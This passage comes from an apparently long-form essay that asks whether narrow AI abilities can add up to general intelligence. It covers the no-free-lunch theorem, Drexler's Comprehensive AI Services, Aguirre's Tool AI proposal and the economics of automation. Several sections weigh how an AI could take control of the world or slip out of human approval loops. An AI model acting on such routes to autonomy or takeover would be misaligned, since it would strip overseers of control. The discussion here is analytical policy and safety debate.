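The argument applies equally to driving a screw or finding a missile site. It convincingly explains why success at one task proves so little about general intelligence, and Deep Blue's history fits it well. But it does not rule out that work on narrow systems could contribute to general ones. Chollet noted in 2019 that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not yet been applied outside board games, but in 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to look for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). The engineers still had to recast the problem as a game and, as with each board game, train a new network.

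### The No Free Lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search algorithms in 1997, seems to rule out general intelligence. Search algorithms look for the best of many possible solutions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) explains that the theorem covers all functions from one finite set to another. If every function counts equally, all search algorithms perform equally well on average, and none does better than blind search. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) gives the intuition that any algorithm that relies on a pattern will sometimes encounter a problem where that pattern misleads it.

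A similar theorem covers learning from examples. Suppose someone notes whether a lamp is on or off at noon for three days and has to predict the fourth. Of the 16 possible four-day records, two begin with on, on, on. The lamp is on for the fourth day in one and off in the other, and the same is true of any other beginning. If all 16 records are equally likely, the first three days contain no information about the fourth. Predicting "the same as yesterday" will be right half the time, as will predicting the opposite, and a more intelligent predictor will do no better.

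The theorem assumes that all possible problems count equally. If the lamp stays as it was the day before nine times out of ten, predicting no change is right 90% of the time, while predicting a change is right only 10% of the time.

A world in which every possible record is equally likely would be almost pure noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, quantify this with the same measure of complexity as Legg and Hutter. The chance that a long random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter is at most about one in 500,000. But real data usually compress very well because they contain regularities.

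Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, all algorithms perform equally on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which input goes with which output in any of its problems always produces a problem that is also in the set. Maps of hills fail this test, because shuffling the heights of all the points on a map produces a jumble of spikes unlike any real landscape. Sets that pass are extremely rare. With ten inputs and two possible outputs, there are 1,024 functions and about 10³⁰⁸ ways to choose a set of them, but only 2,047 of those sets are closed under permutation.

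Regularities make general learning possible only if different problems share some of them. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training networks designed for images on tables of data, such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged as pictures. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks learned patterns that held for new examples. The researchers attribute this to the networks' tendency to learn simple patterns, which the data also tends to contain. They also point out that a single type of network, the transformer, now handles many tasks that used to require separate designs.

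Wolpert stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that knowing regularities exist does not show which algorithm to use. If the lamp usually changed from one day to the next, predicting "the same as yesterday" would be worse than tossing a coin. A general learner needs assumptions that suit the world it is in. Chollet makes the same point about people, who learn some things quickly because they are born with useful assumptions about objects, numbers, space and other people's goals.

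The theorem is therefore a good argument against a system that could learn equally well in every conceivable world, but not against one that could learn nearly everything people care about in this world. Yann LeCun and colleagues nonetheless use it in their case for specialised AI. The theorem also does not apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives some environments more weight than others. Legg and Hutter conceded that another theorem might limit how well any computable agent can score, but knew of none.

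### Choosing the tasks and their weights

In these formulas, a peak is a high value of V in one environment, and breadth is a reasonably high value in many. But the formulas cannot determine which tasks should count or how much, and the toy agents' ranking depends on that choice.

| How the four results are combined | Generalist | Specialist in A | Specialist in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by simplicity | 0.234 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
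| Same, with the complexities of A and D exchanged | 0.234 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Simple average | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest result | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All the weight on B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they wanted a scale that favoured no culture or species. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity is a reasonable guide when choosing between explanations, but it is much less clear why a simple task should matter more than a complicated one such as nursing.

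Chollet thinks a single absolute scale is a mistake and wants to use tasks that matter to people. Human ability is quite specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. A measure based on human tasks ignores most such weaknesses, so it is useful for judging whether a machine could take over human work, but it would be an unfair way to compare people with a very different kind of mind.

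Putting all the weight on one task is also reasonable for some purposes. A factory owner who only needs bearings loaded should buy the arm that loads them fastest, and has no reason to pay for other abilities.

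## The dispute over whether narrow abilities can add up to general intelligence

Formulas for intelligence can't settle whether a machine with many separate strengths is generally intelligent, because people have to choose the tasks and their weights. Most writers agree that machines are far better than people at some things and worse at others. They disagree about whether a machine with such uneven abilities can be "smarter" than a person at all, whether people are generally intelligent themselves, and whether engineers could build a general system out of narrow ones.

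### Intelligence as many abilities

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most of what people do. Kelly expects machine minds to vary in the same way, each strong in some respects and weak in others.

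He also argues from engineering that improving one part of a design usually makes another worse, so a mind that does everything will lose to a specialist at each speciality. He compares this with physical machines, which as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person two hundred years after the industrial revolution, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. This still seems to be true. The robot that broke Usain Bolt's record, for example, had no hands, so it could not match a person at manual tasks.

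The computer scientist Ed Felten disagrees in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions, but denies that this makes comparison meaningless. Playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting, among other skills. Every major-league center fielder is still a far better player than Felten, because each beats him at all of those skills.

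Suppose a person scores 5 each for memory, reasoning and judgement. A machine that scores 9, 6 and 7 beats the person on all three, so it is better however anyone weights them. Mathematicians call this relation dominance. A machine that scores 10, 9 and 2 does not dominate the person, so whether it is better depends on the weights. If memory and reasoning count equally, it comes out ahead only when judgement makes up less than 60% of the total weight.

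Dominance is a demanding standard, because a machine with a 90% chance of beating people at each of ten unrelated abilities has only a 35% chance of beating them at all ten. With 50 abilities, the chance falls to 0.5%. The odds are better when abilities rise together, as the test scores of language models do. Felten expects that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will pass people in more and more dimensions over time, not all at once.

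A reader objected in a comment on the post that people know the component skills of playing center field but have no such list for intelligence. The objection is fair because a machine that outperforms people on a list of ten abilities may fail at an eleventh that nobody listed. But it also counts against Kelly, who has no list either and so cannot show that people will always be better than machines at something.

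In practice, comparing two things rarely requires one to be better in every respect. A baseball manager can choose between a fast runner and a strong hitter because the aim is to win games. Kelly is probably right that no ranking of minds serves every purpose, but that doesn't rule out a machine that exceeds people at everything needed to run a laboratory or a company.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accepts Kelly's premise in "What are AGI and superintelligence?", a chapter of his online book *Keep the Future Human*. He also rejects the idea of a single "human level", so he defines several thresholds and reserves "full" AGI for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts. No person could meet that standard, since nobody is a leading surgeon, novelist and physicist at once.

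### Whether people are general

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026) that generality may be the wrong goal, since no person is generally intelligent by a strict standard. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required, and people feel general only because they cannot see what they are missing. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is excellent at chess compared with other people but whom an ordinary computer can easily beat. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess.

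*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a thought experiment by LeCun in which a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres running from each of a baby's eyes to the brain and reconnects them in a fixed but random order. All the information still arrives, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. This built-in assumption is a great help in the normal world but would be a handicap in a scrambled one. A simple neural network that treats every pixel alike would learn scrambled pictures as well as normal ones, but it would be worse than the brain at normal ones.

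Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists make better use of limited resources. Ecologists have found that a generalist organism carries traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for any of them. Similarly, a developer who spreads a fixed amount of computing over more unrelated tasks has less for each. The group therefore wants AI research to aim at "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to exceed people at anything important they do and could also do useful things they cannot. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns a new task.

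Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected in 2025 that people who argue this way confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures. They hold that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. On this view, a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

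The four researchers reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so the comparison is beside the point even if it is true. Two examples show how much these limits matter:

- **Time.** A chess program might need 10 billion simple operations to choose a move. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the same operations and find the same move, but at one operation a second this would take about 317 years.
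- **Memory.** A rule with 50 yes-or-no inputs covers about 1,100 trillion possible cases. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to know it is to store every answer, and the brain has only about 100 trillion connections between its cells. Seeing each case once, at one a second, would take some 36 million years.

Hassabis and Musk are right that a person may be able to carry out any computation in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly reply that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks in practice. But every machine has limited time and memory too, so the reply does not show that AI has to be narrower than people. A person can learn languages, plumbing, law and chess with one brain, which is good evidence that a single system can cover at least that range.

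The proposed goal is also broader than the word "specialization" suggests. A system that could quickly learn anything important would satisfy many people's definition of AGI, including those that emphasise learning new skills. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are important. The remaining dispute is mostly a practical one about whether developers should build one system that can specialise when needed or many separate specialists.

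### Combining separate specialists

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agrees that people are not general, but draws a different conclusion about machines. He pointed out in 2020 that programs could already translate between hundreds of languages, win most games and generate art. He argued that an agent with all these abilities would on average outperform any individual across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

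The average depends on how the problems are weighted, as it did with the formal measures. A collection of specialists also needs something to choose between them. Suppose an agent contains 1,000 programs, each perfect at a different task and useless at the rest. It gets all 1,000 tasks right if it always picks the right program, but only one on average if it picks at random. Much of the agent's generality therefore comes from the part that matches problems to programs. If the task is new, none of the programs will help, whichever one the agent picks.

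In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, set out a much more detailed plan for combining specialists, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a system that performs a bounded task on request. His main example is machine translation. A translation service could draw on enormous knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use it only to translate the text and would then stop.

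No fixed list of services could cover every task that people might think of, so Drexler's plan depends on services that develop new services. His argument for these has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks.
2. The work of developing AI consists of human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate AI development, including the development of new services.

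Drexler divides this development into smaller jobs, such as interpreting a request, asking for clarification, proposing a design, testing it, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. None of these jobs requires a single program that rewrites itself.

Drexler's argument starts from the hypothesis that AI will automate all human tasks, including having new ideas. Anyone who accepts this has already accepted that AI as a whole will be as capable as people. The argument is more useful as an account of how the parts of such a system could fit together than as evidence that anyone will manage to build them all. Drexler also expected fundamental innovations in AI to depend on human insight for some time.

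### Matching tasks to services

Drexler suggests that software could match each request to a service in roughly this way:

1. A neural network turns the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar requests get similar lists.
2. Each service has a list of its own, which represents the tasks it does well.
3. The software compares the lists and sends the request to the closest service.
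4. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower system that adapts an old service or trains a new one.
5. If that fails too, the request goes to a still broader and more expensive research system.

One common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the lists have only two numbers, one for vision and one for language, a request to read a handwritten letter in French might be (0.6, 0.8). A handwriting reader at (1, 0) scores 0.6, a translator at (0, 1) scores 0.8, and a service for foreign documents at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.99, so the request goes to that service. Real embeddings can have thousands of numbers, and online shops already use the same method to search billions of products.

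Drexler argues for dividing work this way partly by pointing to human organisations. A chemical company needs chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers, and would gain little by merging their daily work. Together they can do things none of them could do alone.

The comparison gives only limited support to the case for narrow systems, because each of these specialists also has a person's general abilities. The accountant can read an unexpected e-mail, realise that it concerns a chemical leak, and call the right colleague. A company staffed by chess engines and translation programs would have specialists that lack these shared abilities.

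### Goals, coordination and failures

A farm is a good test of the idea that narrow abilities can add up to general intelligence. A yield map may show that one corner of a field always yields poorly. Other services could measure the soil, design a drain and dig the trench, but none of them will help until something decides that the corner is worth fixing, puts the jobs in order and checks next year's harvest.

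In Drexler's model, people choose a goal, such as a higher yield, and services interpret the request and propose ways to achieve it. This is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the combined system is capable, because a system can be general without having goals of its own.

Splitting up the work is harder, because separate parts can each do their jobs and still produce a bad result. Two such mistakes would have happened even with better specialists. In the search for Chinese missile sites, one program discarded a real site that another had detected, and before the Minab strike, an analyst's correct note never reached the targeting database.

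Checking for failures becomes more important as the number of steps grows. Suppose a job takes 50 services in a row, and each does its part correctly 98% of the time. Without checks, the job succeeds only 36% of the time. If a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes and reruns the service, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the success rate rises to about 90%. But the checker has to recognize a correct result at every step, which may require as much knowledge as is built into the services.

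Drexler answers that coordination would also be a service, provided by systems that direct other, narrower services. His answer is consistent, but it requires one part of the system to have a very broad ability. A coordinator that can handle any request, divide it sensibly and recognise any failure is close to what most people mean by general intelligence.

Drexler would largely accept this. He writes that an integrated and extensible set of services would itself be general artificial intelligence, and his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, say that the "C" in CAIS serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI. But he denies that general intelligence must be a single agent with its own goals. He therefore disagrees with believers in AGI far more about how a general system would be organised than about whether one is possible.

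### General-purpose models with specialist tools

General-purpose models have begun to fill the coordinator's role. A person describes a job in ordinary language, and the model makes a plan, sends commands to other programs, reads the results and chooses the next step. GPT-6 Astra did this when it wrote its own route-finding and combat programs for a maze game.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and split the work between them, as the economics writer Noah Smith describes in an essay republished by Asia Times. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to choose the next set. OpenAI reported that this cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

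People chose the goal, GPT-5 planned the experiments, and the laboratory's measurements showed which ideas had failed. Smith quotes a commentator who said the system tested 6,000 combinations in each round, while a human researcher could test 20 to 30 in a good month. At those rates, one round would take the researcher 17 to 25 years. Much of that speed came from the automated equipment, and GPT-5 could not have tested anything without it, but a chess engine connected to the same laboratory could not have planned the experiments.

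Checking is easier when a number shows whether an experiment worked. Smith discusses a Google paper that describes mathematics projects in which the Gemini model proposed an expression, wrote code to test it, and used the error messages to correct itself. In another case, a model found a serious flaw in a cryptography proof that human reviewers had passed. But people still chose the problems, checked every proof and decided which results were new. These accounts date from early 2026 or before, so they may understate what newer models can do without supervision.

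Later developments have weakened part of Drexler's reasoning. In 2019 he thought it would be surprising if one type of network proved best for Go, face recognition and translation, and he found it hard to imagine what generalisation within a single system could mean across all human knowledge. Single models now translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. Drexler has since accepted that language models significantly weaken his argument that one general system would be needlessly complex, though he does not think they refute it.

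Specialists can also develop inside a single model. Drexler describes a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts began with the same design but specialised during training in particular kinds of wording and grammar. General ability may therefore depend on narrow parts. But these parts learned together for a shared purpose, along with the component that chose between them, rather than being built separately and connected afterwards.

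So far, there is much better evidence that general ability can come from a broad model using narrow tools than from combining narrow tools alone. In the laboratory project, the breadth came from GPT-5's training on text about nearly everything, and the tools made it more useful.

### Broad competence with a computer's speed and memory

In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), Smith argues that this combination already deserves to be called superintelligence. Computers had superhuman memory and speed for decades, he says, but could apply them only to narrow problems. In the 1970s, for example, mathematicians used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer checked a very large number of cases, but people first had to work out that checking them would settle the question.

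Smith argues that language models supplied the missing part. They handle language, concepts and patterns about as well as a fairly smart person, and they keep a computer's advantages. A model can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be an expert in many subjects at once, and work without rest. He concludes that AI is already superintelligent, even if its judgement never gets much better than a thoughtful person's.

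The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Smith quotes, gives an example of what this makes possible. Someone with 20 techniques and 1,000 unsolved problems could have AI try every technique on every problem. At a week each, those 20,000 attempts would take a mathematician about 385 years. A computer could make them all without getting bored, even if most were dull and unsuccessful.

Something similar happened with the Erdős problems, a collection of more than 1,000 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By early 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 of them to the solved list in a few months. The tools mostly helped by finding relevant existing results, though in at least two cases a model produced an original proof with little human input. The record at that time fits Smith's argument well, because the gains came more from reading widely than from reasoning better than people.

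Smith acknowledges that AI's abilities remain uneven, but replies that people's are too. His rabbit distinguishes sounds much better than he does, yet nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. People came to dominate other animals without being better at everything.

Smith's conclusion does not follow from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, however, because the AI Smith describes is no better than people in some of the most important domains. Smith himself lists permanent autonomy, long-term memory and highly capable robots among the things AI still lacks. He believes AI could take control of the world if it had these and could also automate its own production from end to end. That is a bold guess, and it implies that today's systems lack something essential.

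The more serious objection is that a missing ability can limit all the others. A model that reads 10,000 papers but cannot retain what it learned last week has to reread them or rely on notes. On ARC-AGI-3, poor memory hid much of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do until OpenAI changed the harness.

The same example also shows how a gap can close without any improvement in the model, since the new harness partly served as a memory. People write things down because they forget them, and use dogs to detect scents they cannot smell themselves. A weakness limits the whole system only when there is no practical way to make up for it. People can still make up for many of AI's weaknesses by choosing its problems, checking its work and doing physical tasks, which is why an uneven model can already be so valuable. But people and AI achieve these results together, so the results are weak evidence that the AI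 could do as well alone.

### Large effects without generality

Narrow abilities may be enough to change the world whether or not they add up to general intelligence. Yampolskiy writes that AI does not have to be general to be dangerous, and that being superior to people in "a few strategic domains" is sufficient. He does not name the domains or defend the claim at length, but candidates include breaking into computers and designing pathogens. A system that did only one of these could cause enormous harm if someone used it to do so.

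A few narrow abilities are probably not enough for a machine to take over by itself. A program that designs a pathogen cannot order the materials, run the laboratory or hide the work from the police. A person or another system would have to do those things. Yampolskiy's claim is therefore more convincing as a warning about people with powerful tools than as a prediction about what a narrow machine would do alone.

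Aguirre wants to take advantage of the same fact. In Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that governments should prevent the development of AGI and encourage powerful "Tool AI" instead. He sees the main danger in systems that combine three properties:

- autonomy, or acting independently
- generality, or a broad range of tasks
- intelligence, or great competence at those tasks

AlphaGo is highly competent but narrow, and a small language model is fairly general but weak and passive, so neither worries him much. Systems with two of the three properties (competence, generality and autonomy) would need careful management, and he would forbid systems with all three at or above the level of the best people.

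He thinks people would lose surprisingly little this way, because some of the most capable systems are narrow. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. A developer could also spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on a few specialities. The result might be superhuman in those specialities and close to an ordinary person elsewhere, and it would avoid some of the odd failures of purely narrow systems.

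For broader jobs, Aguirre suggests combining components, as Drexler does, but with people making the important decisions. No single component would come close to AGI, but the whole system could be highly general and highly capable, provided that people remain part of it.

Aguirre concedes several difficulties with his plan. An expert virology system would probably need stricter rules than its narrowness suggests. Driving safely enough takes extensive knowledge of the world, even though driving seems to be a narrow task. Greatly increasing one of the three properties also tends to increase the other two, and a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

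That last problem also affects Drexler's services. Drexler argued that companies and armies want results, which services could provide, and so have little reason to build an independent agent. But he also wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and that someone would probably build one unless others prevented it. A person who has to approve every step can easily become the slowest part of the system, which gives the system's owner a reason to remove them. Besides good design, Aguirre proposes to prevent this through legal limits on the computing used to train and run AI, enforced partly through the chips themselves, and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties.

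## What past machines and expert surveys say about future machine intelligence

Aguirre's legal limits would be unnecessary if machines could never exceed people at everything. A common reason for thinking that they could is that they have already exceeded people at so much else. AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit*, an article for newcomers to AI safety, begins with skyscrapers that are larger than people, bulldozers that are stronger and aeroplanes that are faster. It expects machines to become much better than people at general problem-solving too. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

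1. People have built machines that far exceed the human body in size, strength and speed.
2. The human level was never a barrier in these cases, because it only reflected what bone and muscle can do.
3. Human intelligence depends on an organ that evolved under tight constraints. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, for example.
4. Engineers don't work under those constraints. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its signals travel millions of times faster than a nerve's.
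5. Machines can therefore eventually exceed people at general problem-solving.

The argument from evolution supports the conclusion better than the bulldozer example does. AISafety.info argues that humans are only the first generally intelligent design that worked, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they were also the best possible. It adds that software is easy to copy and edit. The computers that train a model can then run many copies of it, so the first generally intelligent model would produce a large workforce rather than a single genius.

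Machines already exceed humans in strength, speed and sensing. This is a good argument that human biology sets no ceiling on intelligence, but it doesn't establish when or how someone will build a machine more intelligent than humans. People knew for thousands of years from watching birds that something heavier than air could fly. They couldn't predict from this when someone would build an aeroplane, and the example of birds misled the inventors who tried flapping wings.

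Past machines have also surpassed animals in only some abilities. No bulldozer can heal its own damage or get its fuel by eating plants, as animals do. Engineers may one day build machines that can, but making machines strong did not bring them much closer to this.

One reader objected to AISafety.info's claim that developers could improve a machine's courage and determination along with its intelligence. The reader argued that more courage means less caution, so no machine can maximize both. Another reader replied that a machine could still balance the two better than people do. The reply seems right, because a machine doesn't have to maximize both to exceed people.

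### A formula for power but not for intelligence

Engineers could predict an engine's strength before they built it. For a steam engine, the usual formula is:

horsepower = pressure × stroke length × piston area × power strokes per minute / 33,000

A steam engine produces 40 horsepower if its piston has an area of 500 square inches and a 6-foot stroke, the average pressure is 10 pounds per square inch, and the engine makes 44 power strokes a minute. Doubling the piston's area would double the power, if the boiler could supply enough steam. Power can be calculated this way because it has a single unit and the physics is well understood.

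General intelligence has no agreed unit, and no formula gives a machine's intelligence from its design. The nearest equivalent is a scaling law, which predicts how a model's performance on a given measure improves with more computing. *From AGI to ASI* describes such laws as highly predictive over a limited range but notes that simple ones sometimes break down. It also leaves open how much new ability more computing will produce. If computing grows exponentially, abilities that increase in proportion to it will too, but progress will be slow if each new ability takes several times as much computing as the last.

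The analogy with engines supports the claim that machines can exceed people, but it does not support any particular forecast. People could use the formula for horsepower to calculate how large an engine had to be to replace 100 horses, but nobody can say how large a computer has to be to replace 100 scientists.

### Cognitive industrialisation

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in June 2026 and have since revised, makes a more modest comparison with the industrial revolution. It predicts a "cognitive industrialization" in which the thinking that AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity. Buyers could switch between suppliers of this work much as a factory can switch electricity suppliers.

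The prediction rests on three trends. Every year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in computing hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these multiply effective computing by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply it by 10 billion, enough to replace each copy of an AI model running today with more than one copy for every person alive.

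Even if investment stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed job to about a quarter each year. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost:

| Years from now | Cost if it falls to a quarter each year | Cost if it halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $244,000 | $15.6 million |
| 8 | $15,300 | $3.9 million |
| 10 | $954 | $977,000 |

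The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how much the result depends on the rate. The price of using models has recently fallen even faster than the paper assumes, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the study, though part of the drop comes from competition between suppliers.

This forecast is easier to defend than a forecast of superintelligence because it does not require models to get smarter. It could still fail if useful work increasingly requires larger and more expensive models, especially in contests such as cyber-attack and defence, where each side has to keep up with the other. It could also fail if developers use most of the new computing power for their own research. And if many jobs still include steps that only people can do, those steps will limit how much value the models add, even if they are cheap to run.

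### The slowest step

Imagine a job with ten steps that take an hour each. If a machine makes nine of them instant, the job still takes an hour, so it runs ten times faster at most. Making the machine a million times better at the same nine steps would change nothing. More generally:

speed-up = 1 / (share of time not automated + share automated / machine's speed advantage)

If a machine does nine of a job's ten equally long steps ten times faster, the whole job runs only 5.3 times faster. Most of the possible speedup comes from automating the last few steps. Making half the steps instant makes the job twice as fast, while making 90% of them instant makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast.

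Economists call such limiting steps weak links. The economist Charles Jones gives an example in *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones explains that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

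Mechanized farming had a similar effect on the whole economy. Farms employed 72% of American workers in 1820 and about 1% two centuries later. The workers who left farming could expand the rest of the economy by a factor of about 3.5. Better tractors could not have added much to that, because few workers were left on farms.

An economy is more flexible than a job with fixed steps, because people can do more of whatever has become cheap. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless. Suppose a task accounts for a share *s* of all spending and suddenly becomes free and unlimited, while everything else stays the same. In the standard model, if σ is between 0 and 1, total output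 is multiplied by:

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity σ | Task is 2% of spending | Task is 50% | Task is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 1.08 times | 16 times | 10,000 times |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country 2% richer. If a task that makes up 90% of spending became free and unlimited, output would grow by a factor of anywhere from less than two to ten thousand, depending on the elasticity assumed. At an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no limit. Nobody has observed an economy in which most thinking was free, so any figure for that case is an extrapolation.

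### What weak links imply for growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They found that the productivity of machines at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Over 50 years, that gap more than quadruples a machine's productivity relative to a person's. Automation's main benefit therefore comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave.

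Jones and Tonetti treat hoes, horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite guidance as successive stages of the same process, with AI as the latest. Their forecasts are correspondingly cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projection of only 4% more output by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti also include faster scenarios and describe their numbers as preliminary.

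Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that even the fastest of these scenarios, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. He expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come earlier. American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles output every 35 years. Output doubles in less than six years at 13%, and in less than three at 30%.

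The most important reply to the weak-links argument is that the limit disappears if machines can do every step. In the ten-step job, the last hour of human work keeps the speed-up at ten. If a machine does that work too, the only remaining limits are the machine's own speed and physical delays, such as the time a crop takes to grow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

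People can also remove a difficult step instead of automating it. Plant breeders developed tomatoes that ripened together, which removed the need to pick each one as it ripened. A list of steps that machines cannot do today may therefore overstate the limits on future automation.

The two sides agree about the arithmetic and disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. The history of engines can't resolve this, because no engine could have done all ten steps. Jones accepts that automating intelligence could speed up growth, but he thinks this would require automating the vast majority of weak links first. He also warns that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. Breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so a machine that was superhuman only at software could do great harm by attacking the financial system.

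### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then at Princeton University, gave another reason to expect gradual change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Invention can move very fast while adoption takes decades.

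Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Similarly, a hospital or court would have to change its procedures, training and liability rules to get the full benefit of AI.

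Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. The essay accepts that adoption is difficult but notes that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer in nearly every respect. Its author gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He thinks the gap could be much shorter if AI, unlike the electric motor, becomes good at organising its own adoption.

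Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that machines can do much better than people, especially people with good tools, at some important tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did. This is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, although giving to charity is not necessarily against the donor's interests.

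Slow adoption is weak evidence of how capable machines are. If every laboratory stopped improving its models tomorrow, hospitals might still take 20 years to make good use of the existing ones. A machine could also match people at nearly everything years before most employers had reorganised their work around it.

### Horses and tractors

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors, lorries and cars had replaced most of the rest, although none of them had anything close to a horse's general abilities. A horse can find its way home in the dark, step over a fallen branch, live on grass and reproduce. Farmers paid for very few of these abilities because they mostly wanted something that could pull.

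Tractors replaced horses gradually, partly because early tractors could not do all the pulling. They ploughed well, but most were too low and clumsy to weed between rows of growing corn, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep some horses. In 1924 International Harvester introduced the Farmall, whose high clearance and closely spaced front wheels let it work in row crops as well as plough. Once one tractor could do nearly all the field work, farmers had little reason to feed horses through the winter.

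The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1983 that people might lose their place in production as horses had. The comparison is a fair warning that a machine doesn't need general intelligence to replace a worker. It only has to do what the employer is paying for, which helps explain why narrow machines have had such large effects.

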